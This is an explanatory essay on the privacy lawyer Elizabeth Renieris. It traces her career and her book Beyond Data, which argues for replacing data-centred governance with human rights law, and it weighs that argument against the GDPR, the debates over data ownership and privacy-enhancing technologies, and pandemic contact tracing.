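# Elizabeth Renieris on Human Rights Law as an Alternative to AI Ethics and Data Governance

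## Renieris's career and the legal ideas behind her argument

Elizabeth M. Renieris is a privacy lawyer and a senior research associate at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. In *Beyond Data* (2023), she argues that for fifty years lawmakers have governed technology mainly through rules about data, and that these rules have protected data better than people. She proposes relying instead on human rights law, the treaties, constitutions and court decisions that require states to respect and protect the rights every person has.

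Renieris objects to data-centred governance, which regulates technology by regulating information. She came to this view after years of practising that kind of law. She opens the first chapter of her book by complaining that, after more than half a century of guarding data, we have "largely forgotten to protect people". She told the IET, a British engineering institution, that the book "isn't about data, not really".

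### From Harvard to Oxford

Renieris was a Harvard undergraduate at the same time as Mark Zuckerberg. In 2003 Zuckerberg copied photographs of female students from the online directories of Harvard's residential houses, without permission, and built Facemash, a website where visitors voted for the more attractive of two women. In *Elizabeth Renieris*, a 2023 interview in Information Age, she calls the site the genesis of Facebook and says it "planted a seed" that led her to become a data protection and privacy lawyer. The episode illustrates her later argument. A rule about data would address whether Zuckerberg had permission to copy and reuse the photographs, but much of the injury lay in the contest, which a right to dignity or equal treatment would cover directly.

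Renieris earned a law degree at Vanderbilt and a master's at the London School of Economics. According to her *Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives Committee on Financial Services* (2021), she began her legal career working on cybersecurity policy at the US Department of Homeland Security. She later learned that hackers who breached the federal government's personnel office had obtained her personal information and that of more than 22 million other Americans. She went on to private practice on three continents. MyData's *Elizabeth Renieris*, a biography from about 2019, lists two international law firms and two digital identity startups.

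One of those startups was Evernym, where Renieris was global policy counsel. It worked on self-sovereign identity, in which people hold their own digital credentials, often with records anchored on a blockchain. According to LittleSis' *Elizabeth M. Renieris*, she was then pursuing a "new deal on data" that users would control. She spoke for the company at a conference session on self-sovereign identity and European data law. KuppingerCole's *Privacy & Security in Blockchain ID* (2018) dates the session to 16 May 2018, nine days before the European Union's new data protection regulation began to apply.

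Within two years she was writing against much of this. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard internet research centre where she became a fellow, lists her work by date. In September 2019 she argued that blockchain is incompatible with the core principles of European data protection law. In March 2020 she applied human rights principles to the privacy intrusions of the pandemic, and in April she argued in Slate that people would not really want to sell their data. Another essay that month called for a move beyond individualistic approaches to data governance. The book's main arguments were therefore in place almost three years before it appeared. She had once tried to make user control work, and she told Information Age that she grew frustrated with the limits of data protection and privacy law as tools.

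Her other academic posts overlap considerably. According to KuppingerCole, she worked on "a recalibrated human rights framework for data governance" at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab named her a practitioner fellow for 2021–22. Asked in Stanford PACS's *DCSL Names Practitioner Fellows 2021-22* (2021) how she planned to change the world, she answered, "By challenging the assumptions that gave rise to the likes of Mark Zuckerberg." Her Stanford project concerned digital identity and, according to Stanford CCSRE's *Elizabeth M. Renieris*, aimed to prevent private identity systems from enclosing the digital public sphere. On 26 January 2021, the University of Notre Dame announced her appointment as founding director of its technology ethics lab, a joint venture with IBM. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab announced her Oxford appointment on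 28 October that year.

Renieris has been a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, since December 2022, according to The Org, an online staff directory. She had been writing essays for CIGI since February 2021. The author's note under her January 2022 essay, *Amid the Hype over Web3, Informed Skepticism Is Critical*, calls her a senior fellow, but it also mentions her 2023 book, so the note must have been written later. SXSW London's 2026 biography, *Elizabeth Renieris*, doesn't mention CIGI, and she may no longer hold the post.

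On 16 July 2021, Renieris was one of five witnesses who testified before the US House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. The committee published the online hearing, on digital identity, as *I Am Who I Say I Am* (2021). Her biographies also say she advised the UK Parliament. MyData specifies that she advised the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Blockchain, an informal group of members with none of the powers of a parliamentary committee.

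Renieris is a critic of the technology industry who has worked in and around it for most of her career. She also founded and runs Hackylawyer, a consultancy for what she calls "law and policy engineering". Hackylawyer lists the World Bank, the European Commission, startups and global corporations among those she has advised, and notes her work as guest editor of MIT Sloan Management Review's project on responsible AI. By 2026 she was the first expert-in-residence at the London AI Hub, which London Tech Week's Zarina Choudhari-Stewart describes as a community of more than 5,000 entrepreneurs, researchers and industry leaders, with shared workspace and events.

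MIT Press published Renieris's *Beyond Data: Reclaiming Human Rights at the Dawn of the Metaverse* on 7 February 2023. She had cited it in her 2021 testimony under an earlier title, *A Future Beyond Data*. The book has seven chapters in three parts. "Before Data" covers the history of computing and privacy law, "Data, Data Everywhere" covers the present regime and how large technology companies have adopted the language of privacy, and "Beyond Data" covers newer technologies and her proposal. The chapter on the return to human rights takes up 24 of about 170 pages of main text. This helps explain why the Toronto law professor Anna Su, in a largely favourable July 2023 review titled *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights*, complained that the book is "light on details" about what a human rights approach would look like in practice. Mantelero's *Beyond Data* (2022) is a separate work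 on human rights impact assessment for AI.

### Human rights law and the right to privacy

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948. Its thirty articles include freedom from torture and the right to education. The declaration is a statement by the assembly that states do not join as parties, and it provides no court or committee to hear victims' complaints. Many lawyers hold, however, that parts of it have since become binding as international custom.

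In 1966 the UN General Assembly turned most of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into two treaties, which took effect in 1976 and bind the states that ratify them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as fair trial, free expression, freedom of thought and privacy. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and social security, and it allows states to realise these rights progressively, as their resources permit. Some states have ratified only one covenant. The United States ratified the first in 1992, and China ratified the second in 2001.

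Even a ratified treaty may be of little direct use to an individual. When the United States ratified the covenant, it declared that people cannot rely on it in American courts unless Congress legislates. In Europe, a person who has exhausted the national courts can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty from 1950. National constitutions often protect similar rights, and most successful claims anywhere rest on domestic law. Companies are not parties to any of these treaties. A state's duty to protect people includes protecting them from harm by private firms, but the state normally has to do this by passing and enforcing ordinary laws. Su observes that lawyers have always thought of rights as limits on state power, whereas private companies own much of the technology that worries Renieris.

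On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights without a vote, as Yuval Shany reports in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* (2026). A council resolution can influence how states interpret their existing treaties, but unlike a treaty, it creates no new obligations.

Voluntary AI ethics principles have even less legal force. They are commitments, such as to fairness or transparency, that organisations adopt without being legally required to. These principles multiplied around 2018, and Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* calls the guidelines of that period "toothless". At the time, the group and its allies called for enforceable instruments based on human rights. In her 2021 testimony, Renieris spoke of "hundreds of frameworks for ethical AI principles". Someone harmed by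 a company that ignores its own principles has no legal claim on that ground alone, unless a law, such as one on misleading advertising, covers the broken promise.

Privacy is the right in the Declaration that matters most to her history. Article 12 forbids "arbitrary interference with his privacy, family, home or correspondence" and attacks on a person's honour and reputation, and the first 1966 covenant repeats the rule in binding form. Because the ban covers only arbitrary interference, a state may search a house or open a letter if it has a lawful and adequate reason. In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Renieris describes the right as a set of zones around a person's body, home, family life and correspondence. In her view, people need these zones to use their other rights, since someone the state can watch at home is less free to dissent or worship. She traces this idea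 to the two world wars, when censuses, population registers and conscription systems became commonplace across much of the Western world, and to the Nazis' racially motivated atrocities.

She also holds that these experiences cemented an international consensus about human rights, which is the part of her history most open to criticism. The legal scholar André Dao (2024), in *A Historiography of Amnesia*, argues that writers on technology can treat human rights as uncontested only by forgetting a large body of critical scholarship. He calls her return to human rights a turn to "a nostalgic fantasy of an ahistorical, apolitical human rights past". The 1948 vote on the Universal Declaration gives his argument some support. Eight states abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and colonial powers still ruled much of Africa and Asia, whose people had no vote. The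 later split into two covenants was due in large part to Cold War disagreement over which rights counted as human rights. The treaties still bind the states that later ratified them, many of them former colonies, but she cannot base her case on an original agreement about what the rights require.

### From government databases to the GDPR

Renieris points out that before electronic communications, invading someone's privacy generally took a physical act, such as entering the house or opening a letter. Computers removed that obstacle, and by the late 1960s governments could hold files on whole populations and search them centrally. Legislators passed the first data protection laws in response to these databases. The German state of Hesse passed one in 1970, Sweden passed the first national one in 1973, and West Germany followed in 1977. In France, the press exposed a government plan to link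 official files through a single identification number, and the outcry led to a law in 1978. Its first article provides that computing must not infringe human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties.

The United Nations drew the same connection in a 1970s paper for its Commission on Human Rights, directly linking data processing systems to the threats that Article 12 was meant to guard against.

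Renieris's best source from the period is the jurist Frits Hondius, who in 1975 wrote one of the first books on the new laws. In a definition that Su reproduces, Hondius gave data protection law two jobs. The first was to safeguard the rights, freedoms and interests of people whose personal data a computer stores, processes or passes on. The second was to keep the stored information itself safe from unauthorised changes, loss, destruction and disclosure. The definition puts people ahead of the security of the files, and Su agrees with Renieris that the law has since moved far from it.

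The definition only partly supports Renieris, though, because it already contained some of the narrowing she regrets. Hondius extended protection to individuals *whose personal data* a computer handles, so his wording leaves out a person harmed by a system that holds no data about them. A modern statute may leave that person out too.

The laws then spread and became more alike. In 1981 the Council of Europe, the body behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened for signature the first binding treaty on data protection, whose stated purpose was respect for individuals' rights and freedoms. A 1995 European Union directive required member states to pass matching national laws. As the internet grew, governments became only one of many holders of people's data, and in 2016 the EU replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, which has applied directly in every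 member state since May 2018.

The GDPR governs personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To use such data, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds, of which consent is the best known, and must tell people how it is using their data. Individuals may ask to see their data, and in many cases to correct, erase or transfer it. Regulators can impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Many other countries have since copied the model.

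Renieris argues that lawmakers, and then companies, narrowed the older right to privacy. That right had guarded a person's life against intrusion. Lawmakers derived from it the much narrower idea of data protection, which governed the handling of records. She calls this change the "ICT turn", after information and communications technology. The new rules assumed that people knew who was collecting their data, that it sat in a distinct database, and that it served a definite purpose, so that an individual with enough notice could control its use. Companies then narrowed the idea further by treating privacy as keeping data confidential and secure, which is only the second half of what Hondius had described.

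That second reduction began early. A contributor to the American hobbyist magazine Creative Computing (1976) observed that for a computer manufacturer "data privacy automatically means providing 'data security'". One article proves little about an industry, but it appeared a year after Hondius's book and shows that equating privacy with security is a much older habit than the large internet companies.

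The first reduction is harder to attribute to a departure from human rights. In 1983 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law and recognised that individuals have, in principle, a right to decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data. The judges derived this right from human dignity and the free development of personality. Individual control over data, which Renieris treats as the central illusion of modern privacy law, therefore has roots in human rights law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000, went further and listed data protection as a right separate from respect for private life.

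The change is visible in the legislation. The first article of the 1995 directive required states to protect fundamental rights and freedoms, "in particular" the right to privacy. The first article of the GDPR also protects fundamental rights and freedoms, but it singles out the right to the protection of personal data instead.

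## Why she says laws about data fail to protect people

Renieris objects to the wording of the GDPR's first article, but her more basic objection is that the law's drafters kept the 1970s assumptions of a known collector, a distinct database and a definite purpose. She argues that newer technology has undermined all three, and she calls the idea that an individual can still meaningfully control their data "pure fantasy".

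In Singularity's early 2023 podcast interview *How Data Distracts Us From Human Rights*, she connects the first data laws with the arrival of personal computers in the home. But Hesse and Sweden passed their laws before home computers were common. This mistake barely weakens her argument, because the three assumptions fit a state's central register better than they fit a home computer.

### Sensors, inference and machine learning

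Sensors make it hard to know who is collecting data. Her main example in *Is the Metaverse a Global Panopticon* (2023), an excerpt from the book, is extended reality, meaning headsets and glasses that mix computer images with the wearer's surroundings. A headset may record its wearer's voice, pupil movements, gaze and gait while its cameras and microphones continuously map the room. Visitors to the room have not seen a notice or agreed to be recorded. If the headset also recognises faces or voices, it can identify these visitors without their knowledge.

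Inference weakens the idea of a bounded database. Suppose a lender learns from a million past customers that people with certain shopping habits tend to default. It can then turn down an applicant who has disclosed almost nothing, and deleting the applicant's file would leave the lender's model unchanged. Tisné (2018), in *It's time for a bill of data rights*, argued, using bail and sentencing as examples, that an organisation can use other people's data to draw conclusions about someone who has refused consent.

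Machine learning makes it harder for companies to limit their use of data to the purpose they stated when they collected it. The GDPR allows an organisation to collect data only for specified purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. But developers often discover what a model can predict only after training it, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance. Renieris adds that few companies can map the data they already hold.

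Emotion recognition challenges all of these assumptions at once. A shop display might estimate a passer-by's mood from a camera image, change its advertisement to suit and delete the image within a second. The shop keeps no database and learns no names. Under the GDPR, a facial image gets the special protection for biometric data only if the organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely. But the display has tried to exploit the passer-by's mood. Renieris worries that extended reality will go further, showing people in the same room different versions of it according to their race, gender or income. She is describing what these devices make possible, and documented cases of such harm would strengthen her argument. Still, the central wrongs in her examples are discrimination and manipulation, which rules about record-keeping address only indirectly.

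She believes the focus on data has also distorted how lawyers apply human rights to technology. More than thirty rights are relevant, she told Singularity, but the debate has centered on privacy and free expression. Data can be restricted or shared, so a debate about data naturally becomes a contest between those two rights. Exclusion, unequal treatment and the right to share in scientific progress get much less attention.

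### Why consent gives little control

Notice and consent is the rule that a company may use personal data once it has told people and they have agreed. This gives people control only if they read the notice, understand it, foresee what the company might do with the data and have a realistic alternative if they refuse. Renieris says that people mostly agree as a formality, without reading the notices. She admits that she struggles to choose the right privacy settings on her own devices, even though she works in this field, and that she cannot check whether the settings work.

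Better-written notices would not solve the whole problem. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, describes an "aggregation effect" in *Privacy as Property?*. People give away information in small pieces that each seem harmless, and the danger comes from what a company can learn by combining them. Nobody can weigh that danger when agreeing to share a single piece.

Renieris would shift the burden away from individuals. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Moral Data Markets* (2020), she compares digital life to walking into a building, where visitors don't inspect the structure because they can rely on someone else to have done it. The comparison is good, but it counts against part of her programme. Buildings stay standing because inspectors enforce a detailed technical code, but she is generally suspicious of rules written for particular technologies.

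Her criticism of consent also fits American law better than European law. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data, and a company that obtains it must still keep the data secure, collect no more than it needs and treat people fairly. But the other grounds can leave people with less say. A company relying on its "legitimate interests" decides for itself whether the individual's rights override those interests, and the individual has to find out and object.

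### How privacy became a matter of secrecy

Renieris argues that once companies could treat privacy as a matter of keeping data confidential and secure, they could meet that standard with engineering. They increasingly use privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an organisation use data while exposing less of it.

*On-device processing* runs a program on the user's phone or computer. The raw data stays there, and the company receives only a result or nothing.

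*Homomorphic encryption* lets a company calculate with data it cannot read. A user encrypts a number x and sends it to the company. The company applies a function f to the encrypted number, and the user decrypts the result to get f(x). The method needs far more computing power than ordinary calculation.

*Differential privacy* adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about whether any one person's record is in the data. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

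Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0.1, adding someone's record can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection and less accurate statistics.

*Synthetic data* consists of artificial records. A model learns the patterns in real records and generates new ones with similar patterns, ideally without reproducing any real person's details.

Differential privacy illustrates what such a definition leaves out. Its inventors give the example of a smoker whose insurer raises the premium after a medical study links smoking to cancer. The insurer would have done so whether or not the smoker took part, so by their definition the study did not violate the smoker's privacy. This result is sensible for medical research, but it also means that a company can draw damaging conclusions about a whole group and still fully meet the standard.

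Suppose a phone maker wants to sell targeted advertising without collecting anyone's data. Every phone downloads the same thousand advertisements. A program on the phone reads its owner's messages and app use, infers that the owner is short of money and sleeping badly, and displays an offer for a high-interest loan at two in the morning. The phone maker receives only a noisy national count of how often each advertisement appeared. Although no personal data has left the phone and no employee knows anything about the owner, the program has profiled the owner and used a weak moment to influence them.

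Renieris writes that once privacy means only security and confidentiality, there are "virtually no limits" to what companies can do. This is too strong as a description of European law. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation can share legal responsibility for processing data even if it cannot access that data. A regulator could therefore hold the phone maker responsible for the profiling and demand a legal ground for it. In practice, though, the owner may never notice the profiling, and an investigator who asks the company for the owner's file will find that none exists.

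Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a different kind of on-device surveillance, which Apple planned to use to detect images of child sexual abuse. A program on the phone would have computed a digital fingerprint of each photograph and compared it with fingerprints of known abuse images. The system met Apple's own definition of privacy, but critics objected that it could wrongly flag innocent pictures and that a government could use it against political opponents. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it the following year. Murphy and Shrishak conclude that engineers had treated privacy "as a property of the data", and that in their threat models engineers often trust the platforms and states that people may need protection from.

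In Berkman Klein Center's *Why PETs (privacy-enhancing technologies) may not always be our friends* (2021), Renieris accepts that these techniques can reduce the risks of "legitimate uses of data". The Royal Society, in its *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* programme, argues that they could allow safe and rapid use of sensitive data for public benefit. If several hospitals want to compare survival rates without exchanging patients' records, confidentiality may well be the main problem, and encryption can largely solve it. Renieris's objection applies when the purpose of using the data is in doubt.

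Companies also have a legal incentive to use anonymised or synthetic data. The Open Data Institute notes that anonymised data falls outside data protection law, and *You Still See Me* (2024) argues that builders of AI systems can use such exemptions to strengthen surveillance while complying with the law. Renieris gives the example of companies using synthetic data for purposes that would be unlawful with personal data. The exemption is narrower than this example suggests, because a company that trains a generator on real people's records is still processing personal data. But the GDPR does not apply to what the company then does with properly anonymous output.

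### Privacy as a way to shut out rivals

Renieris also claims that this narrow idea of privacy helps large firms keep users within their own products. If sharing data with outsiders is the main privacy risk, a company can present keeping data in-house as protection. Murphy and Shrishak add that the newer techniques need so many resources that only the few companies that control browsers, operating systems and app stores can realistically use them at scale.

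Her test case was Google's Privacy Sandbox, a project to replace the third-party cookies that let advertisers follow a browser from site to site. In an essay quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Google's Privacy Sandbox Means for Internet Governance* (2021), she wrote, "Google is not ending tracking; it's pivoting to more opaque methods." One part of the project, Topics, came close to the phone example. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a program on the user's device sorted the pages they visited into subjects and compiled a few "top topics" each week. The browser shared a limited set of these with advertisers, with some noise added. This meant some information left the device, though far less than a full browsing history.

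The EFF, an American digital rights group, accepted that this might be better than cookies but called it tracking "by one company instead of dozens". Fortune (2021) reported that publishers and advertising firms had prompted a British antitrust investigation by complaining that the project would entrench Google's power. Google argued in *Working Together to Build a More Private Internet* that blocking cookies without a substitute pushes advertisers towards methods such as fingerprinting, which recognises a browser by its technical characteristics and is harder for users to detect.

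Events have only partly supported Renieris's argument. Too few advertising companies adopted the new tools, and Google announced in October 2025 that it was retiring many of them, including Topics. Axios (2026) described the initiative as officially dead. Google kept third-party cookies in Chrome, so the older form of tracking survived and the feared enclosure did not happen by this route. Her wider point about competition has better support. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple 150 million euros for how it applied its rule that apps must ask before tracking users.

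### The case against owning data

If companies have too much control over personal data, one apparent solution is to make it the individual's property. People could then sell or license their data. A "data dividend" would give them a share of what companies earn from it. The Own Your Own Data Act, a 2019 bill in the US Congress, proposed data ownership, and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang has campaigned for similar ideas.

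Renieris was already arguing against data ownership in *Legal Frameworks for Humanity in the Digital Age* (2019), a workshop paper written while she worked at Evernym. She argued that when a Facebook market-research app paid people for access to their data, the payment did little about the underlying problem. She also objected that data can represent money, speech or health, and that treating all of it as property removes the context that gives it meaning. At that time she wanted new legal frameworks with "inalienable, intrinsic rights in our data". By 2023 she still opposed data ownership, but she argued that there would be "no such thing as digital or data rights, only rights", and that governments should try existing law first.

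She made her fullest case in 2020 at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ownership or rights* (2020) records that she called personal data inseparable from the person and therefore impossible to transfer. This works better as a claim about what the law should allow than as a literal description, since companies transfer personal data constantly. Similarly, surgeons can transplant kidneys, but most countries forbid selling them. Renieris says that recognising something's value, as we do with clean air, doesn't commit us to trading in it. The Dutch legal scholar Anne de Hingh comes close to this position in *Some reflections on dignity as an alternative legal concept in data protection*, arguing that human dignity should act as a constraint and not merely support individual choice.

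Renieris also called ownership a "divide-and-conquer strategy", because people who each seek their own payment lose the bargaining power they would have together. Her prediction is fair for individual sales, but people who own their data could still bargain collectively. Workers sell their own labour and still form unions, and Tisné told the same panel that some versions of data ownership involve cooperatives that pool their members' data.

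She cited copyright as a warning that laws about data are hard to enforce. Copyright owners already have clear legal rights and often a strong financial motive, yet they find it difficult and expensive to stop digital copying. A person trying to trace one purchase history through a chain of data brokers would have a harder task and much less to gain.

Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica employee who co-founded the Own Your Data Foundation, defended data ownership on the panel. Kaiser wanted property rights alongside existing data rights. She compared data to a rented house, where the terms are agreed in advance, the tenant pays, and the owner gets damages if the tenant breaks the terms. Citing Mark Zuckerberg, Kaiser put the value of a user's data to Facebook at $17 a quarter, or about 19 cents a day. That amount would raise the income of someone living on $2 a day by more than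 9 per cent.

The people who most need the money would probably get much less. Facebook reported average revenue of about $7 per user worldwide in the second quarter of 2020, and less than $2 outside North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. A dividend would have to be smaller, because these figures are revenue. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook data, paid about $0.75 for each American voter's profile. An Illinois court explained why such prices are low in a 1995 ruling on a suit by American Express cardholders against the company for selling their names. The judges said that one name was worth little and that the company created the value by combining names into lists.

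Paulius Jurcys makes a more careful argument for ownership. In *Ownership of User-Held Data*, he, Donewald and colleagues limit their claim to data that people have gathered from different services and keep in a personal data cloud. They consider this data an asset in the ordinary legal sense because it is clearly defined, has economic value and can be transferred. Applications would use the data where it is stored instead of taking it away, which could make it easier to switch between services. Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023) similarly distinguish property in a particular copy of data from property in the personal information it contains. If a cloud provider wrongly destroys someone's photographs, property law can recognise the loss without making that person's identity a commodity. Renieris's objections do not defeat this narrower kind of ownership, but owning a personal copy does nothing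 about the copies that companies already hold.

Ignacio Cofone argues in *Beyond Data Ownership* (2021) that most proposals for data ownership are really about *property rules*, under which a right changes hands only by consent and at an agreed price. The alternatives are *liability rules*, under which someone who causes harm pays compensation set by a court, and *inalienability rules*, under which a right cannot be legally transferred at all. Any of these rules can protect a right, whether or not that right counts as ownership.

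Relying on property rules would repeat the failures of consent, because companies know more than individuals, have more bargaining power and can infer information people never sold. Cofone adds that property rules create moral hazard. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $1 per person and prevents $10 of expected harm to that person. The company will buy the safeguard if it must pay for the harm, but not if it has bought the data outright and owes nothing further. Sellers could in theory charge careless buyers more, but they can't tell how a company will treat their data years later.

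This criticism applies only partly to Kaiser's rental model, which includes damages, although these depend on breach of an agreement that the company probably drafted. Cofone would let people sue over privacy harm even if the company had broken no specific statutory rule, and would strengthen the limits on using data for new purposes. Strengthening those limits is an awkward proposal for Renieris because they are rules about data, of the kind already found in the GDPR, and they directly address one of the main dangers of ownership. She may be right to oppose selling data, but that does not show that data law is a mistake.

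### The GDPR's defence

The strongest evidence against her diagnosis is in the GDPR itself, which protects fundamental rights through more than its first article. Before starting high-risk processing, an organisation must assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms. European regulators explain in their guidance that these rights may include free expression, freedom of movement and protection from discrimination. The courts have also extended the law to inferences. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily.

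Renieris's reply concerns how companies and regulators have applied the law. She told Singularity that data laws have allowed industry to comply without addressing their "spirit", meaning the harms to people that motivated them. She called the implementation of the GDPR "very technocratic" and good at creating an appearance of compliance. On this argument, regulators should expect a risk assessment to address what will happen to people, and should not accept encryption as a complete answer. The GDPR's wording allows this, but in practice the company carries out the assessment itself and usually has no duty to publish it.

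The dispute over Facebook's advertising shows that weak enforcement is partly to blame. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept the use of their data for targeted advertising. The Irish regulator fined their parent company, Meta, 390 million euros in January 2023, after other European regulators had overruled its more lenient view. Meta changed its legal justification twice, and by November was asking Europeans to consent to the advertising or pay for a subscription. The law supported the complaint, but a decision took more than four years. The outcome also partly supports Renieris, because the dispute led to another request for consent.

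Better enforcement can do little for people whom data law barely covers, such as someone harmed by a prediction about a group or by a system trained on truly anonymous records. Renieris's criticism of the law itself, rather than how it is applied, is most convincing in these cases.

The gap could widen under the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Under the proposal, whether information counts as personal would depend on whether the organisation holding it can identify the person. The Commission wanted legal certainty, and the Court of Justice had already moved some way in this direction. Murphy and Shrishak warn that the change could encourage companies to replace names with codes to avoid considering people's rights at all.

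## Human rights law as the replacement, tested on digital identity and pandemic technology

Renieris wants governments to start from what a technology does to people, whether or not it uses their personal data. Governments would apply all the rights in the Universal Declaration and the two 1966 covenants, including economic, social and cultural rights. She told Singularity that the right to benefit from scientific progress could cover access to a vaccine, and that the right to take part in cultural life could matter during a lockdown. People have these rights because they are human, so the protection would not change with the technology.

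She still leaves room for detailed rules. She told Singularity that constitutions and human rights are the foundation, that ordinary laws rest on them, and that specific regulations and policies rest on those laws. Most updates for new technology belong at the most specific level. She also supports safety standards, closer scrutiny of mergers and outright bans on some technologies. Allowing detailed rules makes her comparison with building inspection easier to defend, since an inspector can apply a technical code that serves a more general right to safety.

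### New rights or wider readings

Renieris's own statements mainly support broader readings of existing human rights, although Su reads *Beyond Data* as an argument for new ones. According to the catalogue summary of her book, Renieris argues for "a more expansive interpretation of human rights". She told Singularity that lawyers should use and reinterpret existing rights before adding new ones, because overlapping laws can weaken each other. She does not rule out new rights, but treats them as a last resort.

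Her main example is freedom of thought, which she says people have taken for granted because interfering with it was largely impossible. Forced re-education is an obvious exception, but devices that measure brain activity raise a new problem. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, governments may sometimes restrict how people express a belief, but they may never restrict freedom of thought itself, even in an emergency. A court that found an interference therefore could not weigh it against other interests.

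Deciding what counts as interference is difficult. Reading a suspect's thoughts from a forced brain scan probably would count. An advertisement that exploits a mood inferred from someone's face is much harder to separate from ordinary persuasion, and courts have decided too few cases to settle the question. The expert interviewed in UOC's *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, like Renieris, prefers developing existing rights, and adds that governments must protect people from companies that use brain data to influence them.

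### How a rights analysis works

A government can restrict most rights if it can justify doing so. A court first identifies the right that a measure affects. It then checks that the measure has a basis in law, with rules clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it. The measure must also have a legitimate aim, such as protecting public health, and must be necessary, which usually means that no less intrusive option would work about as well. Finally, the court weighs the expected benefit against the harm to people's rights, a test lawyers call proportionality.

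A Dutch court applied this kind of test to SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people for welfare fraud investigations. In February 2020 the court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim but ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life, largely because outsiders could not check how the system chose its targets. The Berkman Klein Center lists an essay Renieris published the day after the ruling that discusses the case as one of two "(small) victories" for privacy. The case is a good example of what she wants from human rights law, although the judges also drew on data protection principles.

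Economic and social rights need a somewhat different analysis. If a government puts welfare applications online and people without smartphones lose their benefits, the main issue may be what the government failed to provide. A court would consider whether it took reasonable steps with the resources it had and avoided discrimination. Renieris says much less about how to apply this part of the law.

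Human rights treaties apply to companies mainly through domestic law. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies also have a responsibility to look for ways their business may harm people's rights, prevent or reduce the harm, report on their efforts and help provide a remedy if they have caused damage. The principles are not binding, so a victim cannot sue for a breach of them, but some countries have turned parts of them into law. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious human rights abuses.

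### Contact tracing

In 2020 many governments introduced apps that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other and warned people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. Much of the argument about these apps was over how they handled data. Apple and Google's design matched contacts on the phone, while France's StopCovid relied on a central server.

In *The Dangers of Blockchain-Enabled “Immunity Passports” for COVID-19*, Renieris, Bucher and Smith (2020) argued that a government can't easily call a measure necessary without evidence that it works. They cited the French data protection regulator, which had said that the government could deploy the StopCovid app only with sufficient proof of its usefulness. Three weeks after its launch, the app had warned only 14 people. The data regulator's demand for proof of usefulness counts against Renieris's view that data law concentrates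 on security and confidentiality.

The notes to *Vaccine Passports Are Not the Solution*, her interview on Tech Won't Save Us, include the claim that contact-tracing apps "did not deliver on their big promises". This is too sweeping. Wymant and colleagues estimated in Nature in 2021 that the app in England and Wales prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in about three months, depending on the method. The app used Apple and Google's design, so in this case a more private app also seems to have been useful.

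Singapore's experience better supports her insistence on clear law. The government had promised to use data from its TraceTogether programme only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The country's criminal procedure code already gave them that power. Parliament then restricted police access to investigations of serious crimes, but by then millions of people had joined, relying on the original promise.

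### Immunity passports and the break with ID2020

An immunity passport would have let people return to work or travel by proving they had recovered from COVID-19. In a May 2020 critique, Renieris, global health researcher Sherri Bucher and software developer Christian Smith argued that such passports could restrict movement, assembly, work and education even if the law didn't require anyone to carry one. They also warned that people who needed work might deliberately infect themselves.

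Their strongest evidence was that antibody tests were unreliable. Suppose that 5 per cent of a population has had the virus, and a test is right 95 per cent of the time for both infected and uninfected people. Out of 10,000 people, 500 have had the virus, and 475 of them test positive. But 5 per cent of the other 9,500 also test positive, another 475 people. Half of the passports would therefore go to people who had never had the virus. Scientists also did not yet know how long immunity lasted.

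Renieris and colleagues were less accurate about what would follow. They thought a vaccine was highly unlikely to be available for widespread global use before 2022. Regulators approved the first vaccines in late 2020, and rich countries vaccinated most adults during 2021, although fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of that year. They also argued in the article that nobody was calling for a measles passport. But two months earlier, Germany had begun requiring proof of measles immunity for children in nurseries and schools, and its Constitutional Court upheld the rule for nurseries and childminders in 2022.

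They had better judgement about the technology. Some developers wanted to record the keys for checking health credentials on a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain jointly. The authors pointed out that venues would need to check credentials offline, that users had no proven way to manage their private keys, and that a person might present someone else's credential. The authors saw no need for a global public registry when ordinary digital certificates could do the job. The EU's COVID certificate later used conventional digital signatures and worked on a large scale without a blockchain.

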